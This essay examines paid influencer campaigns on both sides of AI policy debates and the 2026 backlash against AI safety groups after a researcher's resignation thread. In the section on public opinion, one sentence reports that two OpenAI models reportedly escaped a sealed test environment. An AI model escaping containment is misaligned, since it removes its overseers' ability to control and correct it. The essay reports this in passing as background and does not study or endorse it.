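The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, expects people who endorse a product to disclose "clearly and conspicuously" any payment that viewers would not expect and that might affect how they judge the endorsement. A physicist who takes money to praise a brand of headphones has to disclose the payment. This rule needs better enforcement. In *Turning Trust to Transactions*, a study of YouTubers who earn commission on products they link to, Sun, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) urge regulators to work with platforms on transparency.

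But the rule covers commerce, and a warning about extinction doesn't sell a product. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that no federal regulation requires people to disclose payments for political support on social media, and that only a few states require it. Campaigns for or against AI laws seem much closer to political advocacy than to product advertising, so in most states a creator could probably take money to warn about superintelligence, or to dismiss the danger, without being legally required to disclose the payment.

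Some platforms have rules of their own. YouTube, for example, asks creators to declare paid promotions so that it can show viewers a notice.

A reasonable standard for AI campaigns on either side would therefore go further than the law. Viewers should be able to see that someone paid and who it was, and presenters should believe what they say. If a video carries only an "ad" label, viewers know that someone paid but not whose interests to be wary of.

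### The offer to Sabine Hossenfelder

On 5 September 2026 Sabine Hossenfelder, a German theoretical physicist with a large YouTube following, published a video saying that someone had offered her money to tell viewers AI would kill them. According to Huxiu, which gives the fullest account of what she said, the offer came from a lobbying firm that would not name its client, and the fee was high. The firm had already written the script, including which papers she should cite and how frightened she should look, and left little room for changes. She turned down the offer. She also said that people pay for optimism about AI as well as for doom, and that most such deals never become public.

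The client remains unknown. An AI safety group is the obvious guess, since few others would gain from the message, but Huxiu found no money trail, and Hossenfelder had only the firm's word that there was a client at all. Huxiu discusses FLI's Protect What's Human campaign right after her story, which encourages readers to connect the two, but it gives no evidence that FLI was involved. The style doesn't match that campaign, which recruits ordinary workers and mostly avoids talk of extinction. ControlAI's message does fit, but the sponsorships it is known for carry its name. None of this rules out either group or an unknown one.

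Her account is also the only evidence for the offer. She has no obvious reason to invent it, though a video about refusing a bribe is very clickable, and its title works the same way as those that critics of AI safety channels complain about.

This offer falls further short of the standard than anything else on record from the side that warns about AI. Had she accepted, she would have been reading a script about someone else's fear, and she could not have told viewers who was paying her even if she had wanted to. The offer does harm even though she didn't accept it, because anyone who has heard the story has a reason to wonder whether the next scientist who sounds worried about AI is being paid. Green's viewers had already been asking that. Worrall (2026) repeated the story the next day in *I Was Offered Money to Tell You AI Will Kill Us*, published on Watts Up With That, a blog known for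 disputing mainstream climate science.

### The industry's influencers

Build American AI is the nonprofit arm of the pro-industry political network Leading the Future. According to a WIRED investigation excerpted in The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), marketing agencies acting for it offered creators deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the danger of China's progress in AI. Sample lines for creators included a parent's worry that China could get "personal data from me and my kids". The campaign began with left-leaning women who post about family and lifestyle, then also sought political commentators and business figures.

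At TikTok's advertising prices of $5 to $15 per thousand views, $5,000 would buy between 330,000 and a million views. Unless a creator's video gets that many, the sponsor is paying mostly for the audience's trust in the creator. One of the mothers who took part had 412,000 Instagram followers, and she and another influencer labelled their posts as advertisements without naming Build American AI. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, calls these "undisclosed" advertisements. That description is only partly right, because viewers could tell that someone had paid but not who.

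Most of the posts that Model Republic investigated on X lacked even the label. Its reporter, Philip Dowdell, followed the shortened links in them and found that they all went through the same tracking address, mycreator.studio, before reaching the article. Many of the final web addresses listed "urban_legend" as the source of the click, which suggests that Urban Legend, a right-wing influencer marketing firm, was involved. An archived copy of the firm's software from 2023 includes terms under which creators earn a fee for each "conversion", such as a click or a sign-up. Among more than 8,000 posts of this kind, most of them unrelated to AI, Dowdell counted at least two dozen AI campaigns.

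This is strong evidence that Urban Legend organised the posts, and good evidence that the influencers earned money from them. It is much less certain who paid Urban Legend. One post was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a group linked to David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar. Several helped Nvidia, but that doesn't prove the company paid for them. Urban Legend declined to comment. Model Republic isn't neutral either, as it shares its social media accounts with The Midas Project, a watchdog that investigates the industry's political groups.

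In an earlier Model Republic report, *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, Johnston (2026) found suspicious similarities between posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Similar wording is weaker evidence of payment than a tracked link, because people on the same side often copy one another.

Paying by the click also encourages misleading clickbait, because an influencer earns the fee even if the reader is disappointed a second later. On YouTube, by contrast, a title that disappoints viewers reduces the video's watch time.

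| What the money bought | Who shaped the words | Could viewers see who paid? |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI: Rational Animations video | Channel's writer and ControlAI's chief executive | Yes, at the end |
| ControlAI: SciShow episode | Green softened the extinction claim | Yes |
| FLI: recruited creators | Creators, within a common framework | Unclear |
| Frame Fellowship: eight weeks of work | Creators, with 60% about AI | Unclear for individual posts |
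| Offer to Hossenfelder (refused) | The lobbying firm | No, and neither could she |
| Build American AI: posts by mothers | Creators, with sample lines | Labelled as ads, payer not named |
| Urban Legend: posts on X | Unclear | Mostly no |

On the available evidence, the industry's allies have done worse on disclosure, and they have more to spend. Leading the Future says it has raised or been promised more than $140 million, according to Huxiu, compared with FLI's $8 million. But journalists and watchdogs have also looked much harder at the industry's side. Dowdell found that three of the articles Urban Legend's influencers promoted took a cautionary or pro-safety line on AI, and he doesn't identify who paid for those.

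## Backlash: what public controversies show

Critics of attention-optimized tactics also fear political backlash. They argue that a loud enough warning will make the AI industry and its allies retaliate, and that a careless one will give them weaknesses to attack. Two controversies in 2026, one that began with seven plain posts on X and another that began with a Molotov cocktail, bear on this concern.

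### Seven posts on X

On 8 September 2026, the 27-year-old researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Five days later, the blogger paddo (2026) put the thread at 169 million views in *I Agree With Jacob*. That was 28 times as many as Jan Leike got in May 2024, when he left OpenAI with a similar complaint.

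Coxon's seven-post thread had no thumbnail, but it still lost some of its meaning when headlines took a phrase from it. The full thread was more careful. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the labs' safety work was too weak for the pressure on it, not that it was fake. Coxon argued that researchers who can see the danger carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

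X counts a view each time a post appears on someone's screen, so its view counts are closer to YouTube's impressions than to YouTube's views. Drew Spartz's "murder" video probably had between 100 and 500 million impressions, and Coxon's thread may not have had more. But anyone who paused on Coxon's first post had read the whole accusation, while people who scrolled past the video had seen only its title.

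The thread also seems to have raised the salience of AI, which years of campaigning had hardly done. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, cites polling by Blue Rose Research suggesting that it rose more in one week than in the whole year before. It rose from a low base. In November, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours still judged that the issue was not extremely important to most voters.

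### Why this warning and not the others

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted Coxon's thread as at least the fifth prominent warning from inside the field since 2023. Some earlier warnings came from far more senior people, including Geoffrey Hinton. Leike's post got 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, writing that "the world is in peril", his post got about a million views in 48 hours. The total evidently kept rising, since The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* reports more than 7 million. Even by that count, Coxon's audience was about 24 times as large.

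Coxon's defenders could point out that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Economists call this a costly signal, meaning an act that would be too expensive for someone who did not mean it. It is a good reason to think he was sincere, but it does not explain his reach well, because the thread already had more than 115 million views when Axios published the fact. Leike and Sharma had also given up their jobs.

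Support from inside the company fits the timing better. Within hours Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Readers who might have dismissed Coxon as a disgruntled employee could see that colleagues who still worked there thought he was right.

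Lichtenberg's preferred explanation is that the public was ready. Opinion on data centres moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026, and by September 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them rapidly was not a good thing. Anger about electricity bills may well make people more willing to believe the worst of AI companies, but it can't be the whole explanation. In July, when opinion was already hostile, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for slowing development, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a sealed test environment. That letter had many more signatories, some far better known than Coxon, yet it caused no comparable stir.

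Lichtenberg also offers what he calls a less comfortable explanation, from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In an "availability cascade", a claim comes to seem more plausible simply because people keep meeting it, whether or not it is true. Small advantages can then grow enormously. Suppose that every view of a post leads, through sharing and recommendation, to r further views on average. Then

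total views = first views / (1 − r)

If a post gets 300,000 first views and each view leads to an average of 0.95 more (r = 0.95), it ends up with 6 million views, about as many as Leike's. With r = 0.998, it ends up with 150 million. The numbers are invented, but they show how a 5% rise in people's readiness to pass something on can multiply its audience by 25. Hubinger's reply, a grievance about electricity, the bluntness of "gambling with our lives" or luck could each have caused such a rise, and nobody can tell from the view count which one did.

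The thread does not prove that sincerity works better than packaging, because the earlier warnings were sincere too. Coxon's opening was also a very good hook, whether or not he designed it as one. He gave his news in five words and told readers in the same post that their own lives were at stake.

### The search for an organiser

The first political response crossed party lines. Within about 48 hours, Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. Bernie Sanders, on the left, was already working on a bill to pause AI development.

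Suspicion came nearly as fast. On 10 September Bolt (2026), in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, told readers of the conservative site Townhall that the story had become "a lot more complicated". Five days later the editors of Issues & Insights argued that the panic "can't be organic", in a piece that Welborn (2026) shared with HotAir readers in *Who’s Orchestrating The AI-Hysteria Campaign?*. They reasoned that Stephen Hawking and the heads of the leading labs had said much the same years before without such an effect, so somebody must have arranged it this time. The same reasoning would treat any warning that catches on after earlier ones failed as orchestrated.

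Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent decades trying to build artificial general intelligence, made a better case the same day. In 2021, before he worked on any frontier model, Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly taken money from EA funds. According to Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Coxon received a $20,159 scholarship in 2022 from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder and largest donor to EA causes. Goertzel concedes that the exact sum is "online gossip" by now, and that Coxon's fears seem heartfelt. He objects that the public heard about a programmer alarmed by his own work, although Coxon had been alarmed before he started.

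If Goertzel's history is right, the resignation is somewhat weaker evidence, because someone who joins a lab expecting the worst needs to see less there before leaving than someone who joins relaxed. That doesn't weaken Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan. Goertzel also claims that Coxon timed his resignation for maximum effect as part of a "playbook", but this is a guess. Coxon could have waited two months and kept the shares, although giving them up did make a better story.

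Coxon had insisted that he was not working with any outside organisation, but on 24 September the publication Pirate Wires reported that, according to unnamed sources, his interviews were being booked by DEY., a public relations firm with many prominent AI safety figures among its clients. SmokingJoe (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, copied the publication's summary to the conservative forum Free Republic. In it, a source with direct knowledge said that DEY. had also booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares of MIRI, and that these overlapped with Coxon's announcement.

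If DEY. stepped in after the thread spread, it was helping an unprepared man with a flood of requests, and his denial may have been true when he made it. The allegation about the booking of Soares matters much more, because it suggests that the firm knew what was coming. Even that could be coincidence, since a firm that represents many AI safety figures presumably books interviews for them all the time. Neither allegation explains how the thread passed 115 million views in about a day on X, where a television booking makes little difference.

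The report did damage Coxon's credibility. Most people in the news use a publicist, and if he had said that a firm was helping with interviews, Pirate Wires would have had very little to reveal. By the next morning, the conservative site RedState had published *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (Smith, 2026), with "whistleblower" in quotation marks. The "receipts" were, in Pirate Wires' summary, the word of unnamed people, so critics of a supposed media stunt also used an attention-grabbing headline.

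### Ten thousand posts

During those weeks, Tyler Johnston of Model Republic used keyword searches and AI tools to gather more than 10,000 posts on X. He picked out dozens of accounts that were pushing the case against AI safety groups and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. Some posts called effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tied AI safety to the "woke left". Others attacked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or argued that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary.

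Versions of these arguments were already old, and each spiked right after Coxon's resignation. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published around the same time, probably explains the interest in METR. Many of the loudest accounts belonged to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the pro-industry groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, or people close to them. Johnston also found heavy posting by commentators with no known industry ties, such as Brian Roemmele and the "Health Ranger" Mike Adams. A few critics on the left, like Jim Stewartson, dismissed safety fears as hype that serves the industry.

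Johnston's charts don't establish that hostility itself grew. He chose accounts because they were taking part in the backlash, then plotted how often they attacked, so a burst of attacks in those weeks was almost bound to appear. He also counted attacks without comparing them to the total number of posts about AI, which rose steeply. If attacks went from 100 a day to 1,000 while all posts about AI went from 10,000 to 100,000, his chart would show a tenfold spike even though attacks stayed at 1% of the conversation. To show that hostility had grown, he would need to fix the list of accounts before 8 September and measure their attacks as a share of all posts about AI.

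Johnston asks whether this was a coordinated campaign. His evidence shows that much of the outcry came from insiders, but an "overlapping web" of accounts doesn't prove coordination, because people with the same interests tend to react to the same news on the same day. Model Republic is also a party to the dispute. To his credit, Johnston grants that AI safety groups are also well funded and trying hard to get their message out, and that any powerful interest group deserves some scepticism.

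The White House joined in by reposting a Pentagon account's declaration that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism". Around the same time, President Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX". Cruz had reacted very differently a few days earlier. Trump's statement is the best evidence in the episode for critics who worry about backlash, because any Republican legislator who takes the danger seriously now has to contradict the president.

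### A Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's gate

On 10 April 2026, five months before Coxon resigned, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's house. About an hour later, police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to smash his way in with a chair. According to *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* (Nolan, 2026), he had a manifesto that warned of humanity's "extinction" at the hands of AI. Two days later, police arrested two more people after someone fired a gun near the house, though it was unclear whether Altman was the target.

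The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a Substack account in the suspect's name had also posted about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Industry insiders, including OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, blamed the attack on incendiary rhetoric from "doomers."

It is reasonable to think that the suspect feared extinction, but much less clear where the fear came from. The book may have frightened him, or he may have sought it out because he was already frightened. He could also have picked up the same idea from the companies. As Nolan notes, technology executives have said for years that their own products are dangerous and could even cause extinction. In the week of the attack, Anthropic launched a model it described as too dangerous for the public. Lehane was also speaking for a company with a strong interest in discrediting people who want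 to regulate it.

His charge can't be dismissed, though. Someone who believes that a few named executives are about to kill everybody has a motive for violence that someone worried about water bills lacks. That danger comes from the claim and would remain under a dull title. Clickbait might add to it by making the threat seem more immediate or the villain more personal, but we can't measure that effect from a single arrest. Better evidence would be a dated record of what the suspect read and watched and when he began to plan, or surveys comparing approval of violence among people who watch a lot of extinction content and equally angry people who don't.

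The attack put campaigners on the defensive, and Fortune ran a separate story on the questions facing PauseAI and another protest group, Stop AI. Transformer concluded from the public's response that protests with hedged demands, such as asking chief executives to pause if everyone else does, attract only limited support, while plenty of people who had never visited LessWrong cheered for young men who attack CEOs. The technology journalist Brian Merchant thought this story went beyond AI safety, because it casts billionaire executives as powerful people whom democracy hardly constrains. Transformer thought the AI safety community had underestimated how widespread the frustration was, and wanted a broad coalition that would turn this anger into political action.

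That advice raises a difficulty. Social Change Lab linked anger to willingness to act, and campaigners who follow that finding will want someone to blame. If a video names a chief executive without at least telling viewers about something lawful they can do, such as writing to their legislator, it leaves them angry with no suggested way to act.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks makes the most ambitious version of the charge against AI safety groups, blaming what he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. Since leaving the White House, he has launched his own AI super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited money on elections.

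The claim that a funded "doomer industry" turned the public against AI doesn't hold up. An NBC News poll in March 2026 found that 26% of voters viewed AI positively and 46% negatively. Among young people, anger about AI rose from 22% to 31% in a year, which Gallup attributed to fears for entry-level jobs. Between April and June 2025, when the newer AI safety channels had barely started, local opponents blocked or delayed 20 data centre projects worth $98 billion. People object to AI mostly over work, electricity and water. They ranked existential risk, the concern a doomer industry would promote, last in the Seismic Foundation's research.

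Sacks's claim about the money is better supported. Donors spent heavily on the AI safety community, and two of the most influential, Moskovitz and the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. The industry's super PACs therefore accuse "doomers" of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and lead author of *AI 2027*, denies that safety advocates raise the alarm to help the labs, but he told the Inquirer that many in the movement risk being "too cozy" with AI companies. Coxon seems unlikely to be acting for Anthropic, since he accused it of gambling with people's lives. But its chief executive mostly agreed with him and kept building, which a suspicious person could see as consistent with advocates helping the labs.

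Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability, says money on both sides has polarised the field. As a result, she argues, policymakers see AI safety as something either to embrace or to push back against, at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. Gizmodo reported that executives and employees of Anthropic would probably help to fund a new pro-safety group, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was among the main backers of the opposing group, Leading the Future.

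Hickok's description fits officials better than it fits the public. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told the Inquirer that AI was the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were all fighting for the same thing. The declaration they had all endorsed was about keeping humans in charge and holding companies accountable, and it left out the most extreme fears. A coalition that broad suggests the issue isn't hopelessly polarised, but it formed around a much milder agenda than MIRI's.

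### Provocation, ammunition or coincidence

Attention-seeking could have provoked the backlash, only given critics material, or had little to do with a fight that lobbying money would have started anyway. The order of events helps distinguish these explanations.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Opponents of California's SB 1047, a bill whose drafters avoided talk of extinction, portray it as a way for established firms to burden rivals |
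| Summer 2025 | AI in Context publishes its first video |
| August 2025 | Leading the Future launches with more than $100 million |
| October 2025 | Sacks and OpenAI's Jason Kwon accuse safety groups of hidden motives |
| November 2025 | The industry's super PAC is campaigning against Alex Bores |
| April 2026 | Lehane blames "doomers" for the attack on Altman's home |
| September 2026 | Coxon resigns, and attacks on AI safety groups spike |

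The industry's money was in place a year before Coxon's thread. Leading the Future launched shortly after the AI 2027 video came out, too soon for the video to have prompted anyone to assemble its $100 million. The industry also spent money against lawmakers. Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress, had sponsored an AI safety law, and he told Semafor that his opponents seemed to be "searching for a boogeyman". Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* describes how the super PAC's nonprofit arm then used a proximate-harms message of its own, running advertisements that called for AI standards that would protect children and jobs while letting American companies win.

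Zeff (2025) reported in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that Sacks and Kwon had accused certain advocates of serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes, and that safety groups called this an attempt at intimidation. Some of the later criticism was AI-generated. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* describes Acutus, a supposed news site that ran attacks on the movement. Model Republic found that humans appeared to have written only three of its 94 articles. The newsletter Obsolete reports that Build American AI had paid a contractor that used AI "journalists" against industry critics. Leading the Future said that a vendor had used the platform without its knowledge, and that it had ended the arrangement. Sponsors had probably also been paying influencers for more than a year. Given these efforts, a quieter movement would probably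 still have faced opposition.

Attention still affected when and how hard the opponents attacked. They went on the offensive in earnest after 8 September because a warning had finally reached a mass audience. But Coxon's thread was blunt, sincere and, as far as anyone has shown, free of paid promotion, so they were reacting to its reach rather than to how it got that reach. Any warning that reaches as many people will probably draw the same response, so the backlash is no more evidence against misleading titles than against honest ones.

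The means matter more in determining what material critics have to use. Much of what they used against Coxon came from the quiet years: a fellowship, a scholarship, a donor's early stake in Anthropic. They also attacked METR, which tests models and makes no viral videos. But undisclosed promotion greatly strengthens the accusation of a paid influence campaign. Three days before Coxon resigned, Sabine Hossenfelder told her viewers about the anonymous offer to pay her for a frightening script. The DEY. report then seemed to confirm what her story had suggested. So far, secrecy about help and money has given opponents better material than exaggerated titles have.

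Researchers could test this more strictly with Johnston's method. They would choose a list of accounts in advance, then measure the share of AI posts that attack safety groups in the weeks around two kinds of event: big videos, such as the SciShow episode that ControlAI sponsored, and political moves, such as a new bill or a primary. Attacks should rise after the videos, even when no law is in prospect, if attention-optimized tactics provoke the backlash, and after the political moves if lobbying does. Sorting the attacks by what they cite would show whether a lurid thumbnail, a hidden payment or an old EA grant draws the most attacks.

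The reactions of people who have not yet taken a side matter most. Sacks was hostile long before Coxon wrote anything, so his contempt does the movement little further harm. Losing Cruz would do much more. Interviewing the staff of undecided legislators before and after the next such episode would measure the damage better than counting posts on X.
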